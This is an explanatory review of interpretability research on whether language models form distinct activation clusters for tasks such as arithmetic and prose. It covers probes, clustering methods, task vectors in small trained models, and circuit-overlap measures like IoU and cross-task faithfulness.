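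The input "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?" was not on the arithmetic side of the boundary. This is a serious problem for the idea that the boundary separates arithmetic from everything else, because the input contains a subtraction sign and a digit, ends in the same characters as the equations, and follows the same instruction. But most of its words are prose, so we would expect this placement if the boundary depended on the overall wording of the input.

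The claim that there are many arithmetic regions goes further than the evidence, for several reasons.

A classifier with two classes has to put every input in one of them, even an input that resembles neither. Here the label depends only on the input's position along one direction, so the "language side" is half of the entire activation space, including regions where neither ordinary language nor equations occur. The distinct clusters do show that the word problems were not simply mixed in with general text, but this study found a distinct cluster for almost every dataset it examined.

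The models also may not have solved the word problems by the time they reached the last token. GSM8K problems usually take several steps, which models normally write out before answering. When Kisako and colleagues (2026) asked models for immediate answers to GSM8K problems and variants with different numbers, Llama-3.1-8B was correct on only 11.4%. If a model has not done the arithmetic, its activations cannot show where the arithmetic happens. The mixed questions are better evidence because accuracy on them was about 55%, but each also requires recalling a fact.

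Finally, a model can go through the expected stages without its activations crossing the boundary. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of sequence at the last token by replacing activations and observing the effect on the answer, which is a more direct test than a probe. They wrote 3,600 short problems, such as one where a person has 5 of something and buys 3 more. They took the last token's activation from a problem that used letters and required *x* − *y*, and inserted it into the 5 + 3 problem. At the middle layers, this shifted the model's preferred answer from 8 to 2, because the model combined the subtraction from the first problem with the numbers from the second.

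So Llama-3 8B appears to identify the operation first and then calculate, at a single token position. The two results are compatible because the classifier measures an activation's position along only one of thousands of directions. Information about the operation and the numbers can enter along the other directions and change the answer while the activation stays on the language side.

Cheng and colleagues transferred operations only between word problems, so their experiment does not show whether a model uses the same calculation for word problems and bare equations. It does undermine the argument that, because activations for word problems stay in one region, a model has no calculation stage for them.

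### Causal tests and replications

Kisako and colleagues write that they only observed the geometry of the activations, and that establishing whether this geometry corresponds to what the models can do would require a causal analysis.

The comparison with brain imaging needs the same caution. A brain scan shows which groups of cells are more active, so tasks that activate different areas use different cells. But activations in different regions of a model's activation space are different values of the same list of numbers, and the same attention heads and neurons may process both.

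No other group appears to have directly replicated the 2025 measurements. Later research has mostly looked for the components that each task uses. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 46 tasks, including arithmetic, and found that tasks that rely on different brain networks in people use largely distinct sets of neurons in the models.

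## Grouping many tasks, and grouping without task labels

Comparing language with arithmetic can show that the two differ, but not whether they differ more than language tasks differ from each other. Some researchers have therefore compared many tasks at once. Others have clustered activations without using task labels, to see whether the resulting groups correspond to tasks.

### Twenty-two tasks in nine models

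In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) grouped 22 tasks while studying quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. They used 200 examples of each task and nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenLLaMA families.

They described each task by a head-deviation profile, which has one entry for every attention head in the model:

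entry for a head = its activation on this task − its average activation over all 22 tasks

A head that is equally active on every task contributes nothing to the profile, so the profile shows which heads are more or less active than usual. Two tasks count as similar if their profiles have high cosine similarity.

Subtracting the average makes this similarity depend on which tasks are in the set. With only two tasks, the profiles would be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1, however alike the tasks were. The profiles can therefore show which of the 22 tasks are most alike, but not how alike any two are in absolute terms.

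Hu and Ramachandran then built a tree with Ward linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering. At each step it merges the two groups that can join with the smallest increase in the total squared distance between points and the centres of their groups. For groups with *m* and *n* members, the increase is

*mn* ÷ (*m* + *n*) × (distance between the two centres)²

The first factor grows with the size of the groups, so Ward linkage delays merging two large groups even when their centres are fairly close.

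To decide where to cut the tree, Hu and Ramachandran calculated the silhouette score for every number of groups from two to eight. The score was clearly highest at two, and in every model those two groups were formal or structured tasks and everything else. The score also had a second, broader plateau around five groups. They report five because it was the finest division that stayed stable in all nine models.

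| Group | Tasks | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or structured | Dyck languages, LSAT analytical reasoning, CS algorithms, operators, repeat-copy logic | Closing brackets correctly, solving logic puzzles, applying newly defined operators |
| Short-context completion | COPA, OpenBookQA, LAMBADA, Winograd, WinoGrande | Choosing a likely cause or effect, answering science questions, predicting a passage's last word, working out what a word refers to |
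| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, BoolQ and, in seven models, CoQA | Answering questions about a passage |
| Factual retrieval | Jeopardy, QA Wikidata | Recalling facts |
| Multiple-choice selection | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA | Picking the right answer or the likeliest continuation |

The split into two groups looks like the division between language and arithmetic, but the 22 tasks include no plain arithmetic problems, so it is unclear which group "3*1-2=?" would belong to.

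Two tasks were exceptions. Language identification, which asks what language a text is in, clustered with the formal tasks in seven of the nine models. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that models treat it as pattern matching. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, did not cluster consistently with any other tasks and appeared with seven different sets of them.

Hu and Ramachandran argue that the groups reflect what the tasks demand rather than their surface labels. They note, for example, that ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge were grouped together in all nine models, but this is weak evidence because the two are halves of one dataset and share a format. The LSAT puzzles are a better example because they are written in ordinary prose, yet fall into the same group as strings of brackets.

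OpenBookQA, however, is in a different group from ARC, although both consist of multiple-choice science questions at school level. The cause could be something about the prompts, such as their length or the number of solved examples before each question.

When Hu and Ramachandran added feed-forward neurons to the profiles, the groups became less distinct in eight of the nine models. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, the silhouette score fell from 0.54 to 0.43. They used only the heads after that, so their reported groups come from the version of the measure that separates them best.

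### Whether the profiles predicted anything

Hu and Ramachandran wanted to use the profiles to predict which tasks would lose the most accuracy under quantization. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowers accuracy on some tasks much more than on others, and it also changes the profiles. If it lowers accuracy by disrupting the heads a task relies on, the tasks whose profiles change direction most should be the worst affected.

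Across the 198 combinations of task and model, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38. It dropped to 0.05 after Hu and Ramachandran controlled for model and type of task, and it was weak and not significant within each of the five groups. The original correlation therefore came from differences between models and between types of task, and a task's change of direction added almost nothing.

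However, a change in the size of a profile did predict damage under the same controls. This is a problem for the groups because the clustering uses cosine similarity, which ignores size and compares only direction, and direction did not predict damage.

A more direct test of the groups would be to train a model on one task and see whether it improves more on tasks in the same group than on others. Hu and Ramachandran did not do this.

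### Recognising a task from its instruction

Much smaller differences between tasks also produce separate clusters. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied eight tasks in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. Four of the tasks came in pairs with the same inputs but different instructions. In one pair, the model had to give the comparative form of an adjective for one task and its antonym for the other.

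The researchers collected 200 rewordings of each instruction and recorded the activation at the last token of each one, a full stop or a colon, before the model had read the adjective. A linear probe identified the task with over 98% accuracy on rewordings outside its training data. It was this accurate both in the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and in versions trained further to follow instructions, so the separation does not depend on instruction training.

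A two-dimensional plot of the same activations showed recognisable groups that straight lines could not fully separate. The plot used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best distinguish groups with known labels. With eight groups, a plot of only two such directions can leave out most of the separation.

As with Kisako and colleagues' probes, wording is a possible explanation, since most rewordings of the antonym instruction probably contain "antonym" or "opposite".

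Besides probing, Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced the instruction with a filler token and inserted the original instruction's activation there. The correct answer then moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model can use what that activation contains. They also traced which attention heads were active after the instruction in the 1-billion-parameter models. For three of the four paired tasks, the pattern was nearly identical in the first layers and diverged only later. Tasks with clearly separate activations can therefore share much of their early processing.

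### Clusters of tokens

When researchers leave out task labels and cluster the activations of individual tokens, most of the groups do not correspond to tasks. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, recorded activations from The Pile, a large collection of text, at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to 100 million activations at a time. This method assumes that every activation comes from one of *K* regions:

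activation = centre of the region + a mixture of ten directions specific to that region + noise

K-means describes each cluster only by its centre, whereas this method also learns the main ways activations vary within the cluster. The researchers set *K* to 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000.

Some of the regions were narrow and tied to a particular token. One contained uses of the word "National", and its internal directions distinguished sports leagues from government committees. Other regions were broad and covered a theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. The two models differ in size and several design details, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

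A narrow cluster for the word "in" could contain activations from a SQuAD passage, a GSM8K word problem and a news story. At this level of detail, a task is spread over many clusters and shares many of them with other tasks. Arithmetic can form a single cluster only if the researcher uses coarser clusters or represents each problem as one point.

The regions also form larger neighbourhoods. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the models with *K* = 8,000 and had a language model judge whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, and all three did for 20%. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a neighbourhood about emotions, which an analyst could count as one cluster or several.

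Recursive k-means shows the same thing in the form of a tree. It starts with 64 clusters of activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeatedly splits each one in two. The resulting groups are lexical, syntactic or semantic. The first 64 include adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical text. The noun cluster splits into physical things and social or abstract ones, and further splits separate "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence. Not every split is meaningful. For example, when the verb cluster divides, "is", "was", "are" and "be" end up on both sides.

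An activation's region can also leave out information that the answer depends on. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether changing selected parts of an activation changes the model's answer as intended. For facts about a city's country, language and continent, the centres of Gemma's regions worked about as well as the full description. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with only the centres, because the model's choice depended heavily on where the activation lay within its region.

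### One set of questions at different depths

Clusters can change completely between layers even when the inputs and the token position stay the same. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. It compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains solved examples and the weights do not change.

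They grouped the last token's activations with a method that looks for density peaks, which are places where activations are packed more tightly than in the surrounding area. The method merges two peaks if the dip in density between them could be due to chance. The analyst chooses how strict this test is, and the number of clusters then follows from the data.

In Llama 3 8B, prompts with solved examples produced about 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of the model and only 10 to 20 after layer 16. The early clusters closely matched the questions' subjects. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one, reached 0.82 with five solved examples but stayed below 0.27 without any. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Related subjects were close together in the tree, with mathematics near physics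 and chemistry.

MMLU has five solved examples for each subject, so a prompt with five examples probably contained six questions on the same subject. The extra subject vocabulary could explain much of the improvement in the early clusters.

Fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3 8B, over 70% of the questions fell into four or five large clusters, each dominated by one answer letter. So a chemistry question and a history question that both have the answer B could be in different clusters at layer 4 but in the same cluster at layer 25.

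With few-shot prompting, the later clusters hardly matched the answer letters, even though Llama 3 8B was about as accurate as it was after fine-tuning. The model therefore did not need clear answer clusters to perform at that level. The difference between the two methods was much smaller in Llama 3 70B, where few-shot prompting also produced large clusters for the answer letters.

### Divisions within mathematics

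Arithmetic and other mathematical tasks do not form a single natural group either. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve 3,800 problems from five sources, including GSM8K and the DeepMind Mathematics dataset. For each solution, they multiplied the size of the activations in different parts of the model by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to the weights there. They then clustered the results with k-means.

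Two language-model judges found a specific shared approach, such as checking every possible case, in 77% to 82% of the clusters, but in only 6% to 11% of the comparison sets, which mixed solutions from different clusters. Asking for a different approach to the same problem usually moved the solution to another cluster in seven of the eight models, while rewording the problem usually did not.

One of the paper's tests is weak evidence for distinct clusters. The clusters had a higher silhouette score than random groups of the same sizes in all 40 combinations of model and source, but k-means would normally pass this test even on a single, uniform cloud of points. The experiment with different approaches is more convincing, although a different approach also produces a different written solution, and the difference in text alone might change the cluster.

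Goudarzi and colleagues clustered each source separately, so their results do not show whether a word problem and a bare equation that need the same approach would share a cluster. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which derives its clusters from circuits, also found divisions within arithmetic, with three variants in separate clusters on Llama.

The choice of data to cluster can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) recorded activations from a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems. They made 64 clusters with k-means and merged them into 12 groups. The groups mostly matched individual words, and the assigned group often changed from one token to the next. They then trained a small network to compress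 the activations up to each token into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next 128. Applying the same clustering procedure to the compressed activations gave longer phases, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. The evidence is mainly a set of example solutions, but it shows that one layer can yield clusters of words or clusters of reasoning steps.

### Where to cut the tree

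Even if researchers agreed on the layer, the token and the measure, the number of clusters would depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose web text, question answering, addition and multiplication each form a tight group of equal size. Points are 1 apart within a group, 3 apart between the two language groups or between the two arithmetic groups, and 10 apart between language and arithmetic.

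With two clusters, a point's average distance to the rest of its cluster is about 2 and its distance to the other cluster is 10, which gives a silhouette score of 0.8. With four clusters, those distances are 1 and 3, and the score is 0.67. An analyst who picks the number of clusters with the highest score will report one language cluster and one arithmetic cluster.

If the analyst removes the arithmetic problems and repeats the analysis, the best two clusters are web text and question answering, with a score of 0.67. Their activations are the same as before, and they had counted as one cluster only because arithmetic was so much farther away.

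The silhouette score also cannot be used to select a single cluster, because it is defined only for two or more. Hu and Ramachandran started their search at two groups, and Goudarzi and colleagues considered only 5 to 12, so neither search could have found that all the inputs belonged together.

Sedov and colleagues' claim that ordinary language tasks share one cluster is therefore true only at some levels of grouping. In Hu and Ramachandran's tree, SQuAD and LAMBADA are together when there are two groups but apart when there are five. LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage, so it is one of the closest tasks in the set to ordinary text prediction.

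The same problem affects the question of whether a model needs a single cluster to generalise broadly. Every tree joins all its points at the top and separates them at the bottom, so language and arithmetic always share a cluster at some level. Researchers could instead test whether the height at which two tasks join predicts how much training on one improves the other.

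## Small models trained on known sets of tasks

Researchers can invent a set of tasks and train a small model only on those tasks. If they give several tasks the same inputs, so that the correct output depends on the task, they can largely rule out wording as the explanation for a cluster. They also know exactly which tasks the model has seen, and can record its activations throughout training to find out when clusters appear.

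### Invented instructions

Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, a paper they first posted in 2024, trained a six-layer model with 23 million parameters to follow instructions in an invented language. Each training sequence contained an instruction, one input symbol and one output symbol. A task was just a list of five input-output pairs, and the instruction determined which list applied. These made-up examples show the idea:

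| Instruction | Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| q q m k | 1 | D | R |
| h v t v t | 1 | D | R |
| q q w k | 2 | D | B |

The 50 tasks used the same 25 symbols for their inputs and outputs, so each symbol was an input in ten tasks on average. The model therefore could not identify the task from the input alone. A program generated each task's instructions from between one and six patterns, called grammars, so instructions for one task could look unrelated, like the first two in the table. Wu and Varshney also added hard examples, in which changing one symbol of an instruction changed the task, as in the first and third rows. The training sequences did not include task labels.

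If the activations had reflected only wording, instructions from different grammars would have formed separate clusters, and each hard example would have clustered with the instruction it was based on.

Wu and Varshney took the activation at the input symbol, from which the model predicts the output. They clustered these activations using k-means, with the number of clusters set to the true number of tasks, then scored how well the clusters matched the tasks. At the embedding layer, where the activation depends only on the input symbol, the score hardly changed during training. At higher layers it rose, then levelled off. In the 2024 version, they report a final F1 score of over 0.9 (1 is a perfect match) on data that included the hard examples. The model had mostly grouped together different grammars for the same task and separated similar instructions for different tasks.

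Instructions from the same grammar formed smaller groups inside a task's cluster. When Wu and Varshney gave some tasks three pairs in common, those tasks' clusters lay close together.

The clusters may be less tidy than the scores suggest. Each analysis covered only five or ten tasks, and Wu and Varshney applied t-SNE before k-means whenever this improved the result. In a second test, without t-SNE, they found the ten training sequences nearest to each sequence with a new instruction. The share of these neighbours with the same task rose sharply during training. However, the new instructions came from the same grammars as the training instructions, so this test is weaker evidence against the possibility that wording explains the result.

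### Clusters and accuracy

The model's accuracy stayed near zero for the first few passes through the data and then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model first learned to identify the tasks and then to perform them. By contrast, *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a small model trained on regression problems that learned to encode the task and to use that encoding at the same time.

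In the highest layers, the correlation between clustering and accuracy during training was above 0.6. This is weak evidence that clusters helped, because both improved as training went on.

Another of Wu and Varshney's experiments is more informative because it changed the clusters directly. They first trained a smaller model to predict a task label after each instruction, which produced task clusters before the model had seen any input-output pairs. The model then learned the tasks faster and reached higher accuracy on new instructions than a model without this preparation or one first trained on instructions without labels. This resembles the experiment that Sedov and colleagues proposed, although the labels also indicated which grammars belonged together, which could have helped by itself.

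These results all concern new instructions for familiar tasks. The training data included every input-output pair, so the study cannot show whether clusters help a model learn a new task.

### Recognising a task or working it out

A model can also infer a task from examples in its input, without any instruction, which researchers call in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied it in a two-layer model trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences of states where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each task was a different table of these probabilities for the same ten states. For example, state 3 might usually lead to state 7 in one chain and to state 1 in another. The model read up to 256 states from one chain and predicted the next state at each step.

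The model can do this well in two ways. It can store the tables for its training chains, recognise which chain it is reading and use that chain's table. Or it can count which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Counting works on any chain but needs a longer sequence than recognition, which fails on chains that were not in the training set.

The model's choice depended on *K*, the number of training chains:

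| Training chains | Solution |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting at first, then recognition if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | Counting |

The higher threshold is an extrapolation from how long models took to switch.

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between learning to count and learning to recognise the chains. The counting circuit took about the same time to form for any *K* above the threshold, while recognition took longer to learn when there were more chains. To test this explanation, they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they supplied the identity of the chain inside the model, the threshold rose about tenfold.

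That second result complicates the case for encouraging task clusters. Wu and Varshney's labels helped a model learn its training tasks. But in Gibson and colleagues' experiment, when the task was easier to identify, the model needed far more variety before it learned a method that worked on new tasks.

### The task signal and the patching experiment

In the recognition solution, the first layer computes a vector λ for each pair of neighbouring states, and the attention part of the second layer averages these vectors:

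task vector = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence so far

The second layer's feed-forward part combines this average with the current state to predict the next state. Long sequences from the same chain contain each pair in similar proportions, so their averages are similar and form a cluster.

The function λ has to be nonlinear. If it just added a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, the average would reflect how often each state occurred but not which states tended to follow which.

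With 64 chains, t-SNE plots of the task vectors changed from diffuse clouds early in training to separate clusters later. Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the vectors carried about the chain's identity. This estimate, which is better evidence than the plots, rose towards the maximum of log₂ *K* bits for *K* chains, or 6 bits for 64 chains.

They then tested whether the model used the task vector. They ran the model on a sequence from chain A but replaced the second attention layer's output with that layer's output on a sequence from chain B. The model then made predictions from chain B's table but still used the current state from chain A's sequence. If that state was 3, for example, it predicted whatever usually follows 3 in chain B. Moving the task vector to another task's cluster therefore changed which task the model performed. Researchers have found task vectors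 with similar effects in large language models.

Counting uses an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. It does not require a task vector. The model can therefore predict sequences from a new chain without representing which chain it is reading. This is evidence that generalising broadly does not require a particular arrangement of task clusters.

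Gibson and colleagues found that task vectors could support generalisation to new chains as well as recognition. This occurred in a simplified model that could not form an induction head, if there were enough training chains and the vectors had roughly 100 dimensions or more, enough to hold a ten-by-ten table.

Results from other small models differ on where task information lies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), activations for three main training tasks lay roughly inside a triangle with the three task vectors at its corners, while activations for unfamiliar tasks were nearly at right angles to the triangle's plane. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors formed in small models trained on linear regression, but finds no evidence of them with one input format. So whether a given kind of task produces a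 separate task signal may depend on the input format.

### Arithmetic tasks missing from training

An earlier study used arithmetic to find out when a model can solve tasks it has never seen. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, defined each task by two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*:

*z* = *ax* + *by* mod *p*

Here "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*, which was 29 in the main experiments. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible tasks. The model received examples of *x*, *y* and *z* but never *a* or *b*, and had to predict *z* for a new *x* and *y*.

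Suppose the hidden task is *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and the model has two examples:

- *x* = 1, *y* = 2 gives *z* = 13
- *x* = 2, *y* = 1 gives *z* = 11

For *x* = 3 and *y* = 6, both inputs are three times those in the first example, so the answer is 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves 10 after dividing by 29. This is the method that He and colleagues call ratio matching. It fails for *x* = 4 and *y* = 5, because these inputs are not a multiple of those in either example. But doubling the first example and adding the second gives those inputs, so the answer is 2 × 13 + 11 = 37, which leaves 8. This second method is modular regression. Neither method requires working out *a* and *b*.

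Two-layer models relied on ratio matching even with many examples. There are 30 possible ratios, so 31 random examples would include a match for only about 65% of questions. Four-layer models used ratio matching when they had few examples and modular regression when they had more. Modular regression gave nearly perfect results on unseen tasks.

Whether a model could solve unseen combinations of *a* and *b* depended mainly on the number of training tasks. With about 256 tasks, six-layer models began to solve them but lost the ability if training continued, so He and colleagues had to stop early. Four-layer models kept the ability to the end of training, while two-layer models did not develop it with 256 tasks. With 512 tasks, six-layer models also kept the ability.

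The models needed balanced batches as well as a variety of tasks. He and colleagues chose the training tasks in groups of four that shared values of *a* and *b*, included every task equally in each batch, and used the same inputs for all of them. They could not get the models to train without this arrangement.

The new tasks were also quite similar to the training tasks. Each value of *a* appeared in about nine of the 256 training tasks on average, and so did each value of *b*. An unseen task was therefore usually a new combination of familiar numbers, in the same format and with the same operations.

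He and colleagues mostly fixed the task and varied *x* and *y*, which revealed that activations were grouped by input and by answer. One first-layer attention head arranged the inputs in the same circle of circles for different tasks. In a later head, the arrangement changed with the task, so that head carried some information about the task. In the last layer of the four-layer model, once there were many examples, activations pointed in similar directions when the inputs had the same answer. A model can therefore solve new arithmetic tasks while organising its activations around the parts of the calculation, but these results do not establish whether it also forms task clusters.

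### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a transformer can form task clusters without task labels, and that wording cannot fully explain the clusters. They also show that training on a greater variety of tasks can lead a model to adopt a method that works on new tasks. The thresholds should not carry over to large models, because they depend on the tasks, the size of the model and the length of training.

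Wu and Varshney looked for similar clusters in five open language models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using 16 tasks in three categories: translation, grammar and word meaning, and factual knowledge. K-means recovered the three categories with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.96. But the categories differed in both instructions and inputs, such as countries for some factual tasks and verbs for some grammatical ones, so wording could again explain the clusters. The clusters matched individual tasks much less closely. In LLaMA-7B, the F1 score was 0.96 for the categories and 0.57 for wordings grouped by the task description they came from.

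Even when tasks share a representation, a model may not apply what it learns in one to the others. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), a small model trained on seven tasks that drew on the same map of places came to represent the places similarly across tasks. The model was then fine-tuned on a single task that included a new place, Atlantis. When that task involved angles, the model could use Atlantis in all the others too, but when it involved distances, the model could use Atlantis only for distances. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on some tasks may not act on the shared representation.

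None of these models had to combine prose with arithmetic. Wu and Varshney's grammars come closest, since they express the same task in different ways, much as a sum can be written in digits or in number words. But the training data included every input-output pair for each task, so the model did not have to learn a pair in one grammar and apply it in another. A future experiment could teach some pairs in only one grammar and test whether the model can use them in another.

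## Which parts of the model each task uses

Gibson and colleagues made a small model switch tasks by replacing a single task vector. The same kind of replacement works in large language models, but only at some of the tokens whose activations reveal the task.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts listed solved examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, followed by a new question and "A:". The researchers copied the activation at the final colon into the same position of a prompt with a different question and no examples. This was enough for the model to perform most of the 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where the copied activation recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples produced.

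Even among tasks with the same vocabulary, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations of other tokens that appear in every prompt, such as "Q" and the line break before "A". But for most tasks, copying these activations into another prompt had almost no effect.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a task in a model's activations and controlling it. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eight tasks and clustered the tasks by their average activations at the last token of the solved examples. The tasks fell into three groups: procedural (such as putting a word in capitals), numeric (such as doubling a number) and semantic (such as giving an antonym). Random groupings rarely matched these categories as closely (p = 0.005).

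Yet replacing the activation at that token with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Switching the task required replacing activations throughout the example answers. For three of the task pairs that responded best, replacing all of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked 90% of the time, while replacing ten of them worked 10% of the time. The average success rate over all 56 pairings was 16.7%. The groups were also a poor guide to which replacements would work. Putting a word in capitals and giving its first letter are both procedural tasks, but swapping activations between them failed in both directions.

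The two results are compatible because Cheng and Zhang did not test the token just before the answer, where Li and colleagues found their task vectors. The results show that task activations can form a visible cluster without the model using that cluster to do the task. To find out what the model does use, researchers have to trace the computation from one component to the next.

### The model as a graph

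A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. Each component adds its result to the residual stream, and every later component receives the sum of everything before it, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the small model GPT-2 has on the order of 10,000 edges and Llama-3.1-8B about a million.

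A circuit is a small set of these edges that suffices for a task. Testing one requires pairs of prompts that call for different answers. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, use this pair, among others:

- Clean prompt: "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are"
- Corrupted prompt: "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is"

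The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If the model still favours "are", the circuit is enough for the model to get the verb right.

The usual measure of this preference is the difference between two logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If *m* is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", the circuit's faithfulness is

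*F* = (*m* with the circuit − *m* on the corrupted prompt) ÷ (*m* on the clean prompt − *m* on the corrupted prompt)

Suppose *m* is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2.8 with the circuit. Then *F* is 6.8 ÷ 8 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

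Anything the two prompts have in common cancels out. If both begin with "The answer to", for example, an edge that carries information only about those words has the same value in both runs, so it makes no difference whether the circuit includes it. By contrast, when researchers compare clusters for language and arithmetic, they mostly compare what stays the same within each set of inputs, including its typical wording. A model could therefore represent two tasks in distant clusters and still use the same circuit to process the details of each.

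### Edge attribution patching

The direct way to find a circuit is to corrupt one edge at a time and measure how much *m* changes. With a million edges, this would take a million runs for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For the edge from component *i* to component *j*, the estimate is

(change in *i*'s output between the two prompts) · (gradient of *m* with respect to *j*'s input)

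For each number in *j*'s input, the gradient is the rate at which *m* changes when that number changes slightly. If a number in *i*'s output differs by 2 between the prompts and the corresponding gradient is 0.3, that number contributes 0.6. The estimate for the edge is the sum of these contributions. Estimating every edge in the graph takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training.

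This assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate from one prompt to the other, which is often not the case. On the flat stretches that Janiak and colleagues found between jumps in a model's output, the gradient would be close to zero even for an important edge. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a refinement of the method, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

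The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top ones. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until the circuit's faithfulness reached 0.85. They note that the method is better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of their effects.

### Two measures of similarity

Intersection over union (IoU) compares which edges two circuits contain:

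IoU = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in at least one of them

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, together they contain 180 different edges, so their IoU is 20/180, or about 0.11. That is low but well above chance in a model with 10,000 edges, where two random circuits of this size would share one edge on average, for an IoU of about 0.005.

A difference in size between two circuits limits their IoU. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 400-edge one, their IoU is only 0.25. IoU also counts every edge equally, however much it matters.

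Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. The researcher takes the list of edges from the first task and all the activations from prompts for the second. Suppose the second task is addition, and *m* is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If addition's own circuit brings *m* to 0.8, its faithfulness is 0.6. If a circuit for subject-verb agreement brings *m* to −1.6, its faithfulness on addition is 0.3, half as high.

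This measure depends on direction, since the agreement circuit might perform addition better than the addition circuit performs agreement. It also gives more weight to important edges. Two circuits that share 5% of their edges can still perform each other's tasks if the shared edges account for most of the performance on both.

### Formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues used both measures to test an idea from neuroscience. Mahowald and colleagues had distinguished formal linguistic competence, the ability to get the form of language right, from functional competence, the ability to use language for purposes such as reasoning or recalling facts. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people have a language network that handles formal competence and little else. If a language model has a similar network, its circuits for formal tasks should resemble each other and differ from those for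 functional tasks.

The researchers compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, such as "trult". The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, remembering which object is in which box, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

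Circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other (median IoU 0.15) than with circuits for functional tasks (0.11), which gave little support to the idea of a single formal network. The median between two functional tasks was also 0.11. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital.

Hanna and colleagues also checked whether formal and functional circuits overlap only because both kinds of task use language. They added two tasks without language: bare sums such as "25 + 3 =", which they studied only in Llama-3 8B, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The average IoU between these two tasks and the formal ones was 0.09, close to the median of 0.11 for functional tasks written in prose. The circuit for sums did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for the task about years, although both tasks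 involve numbers.

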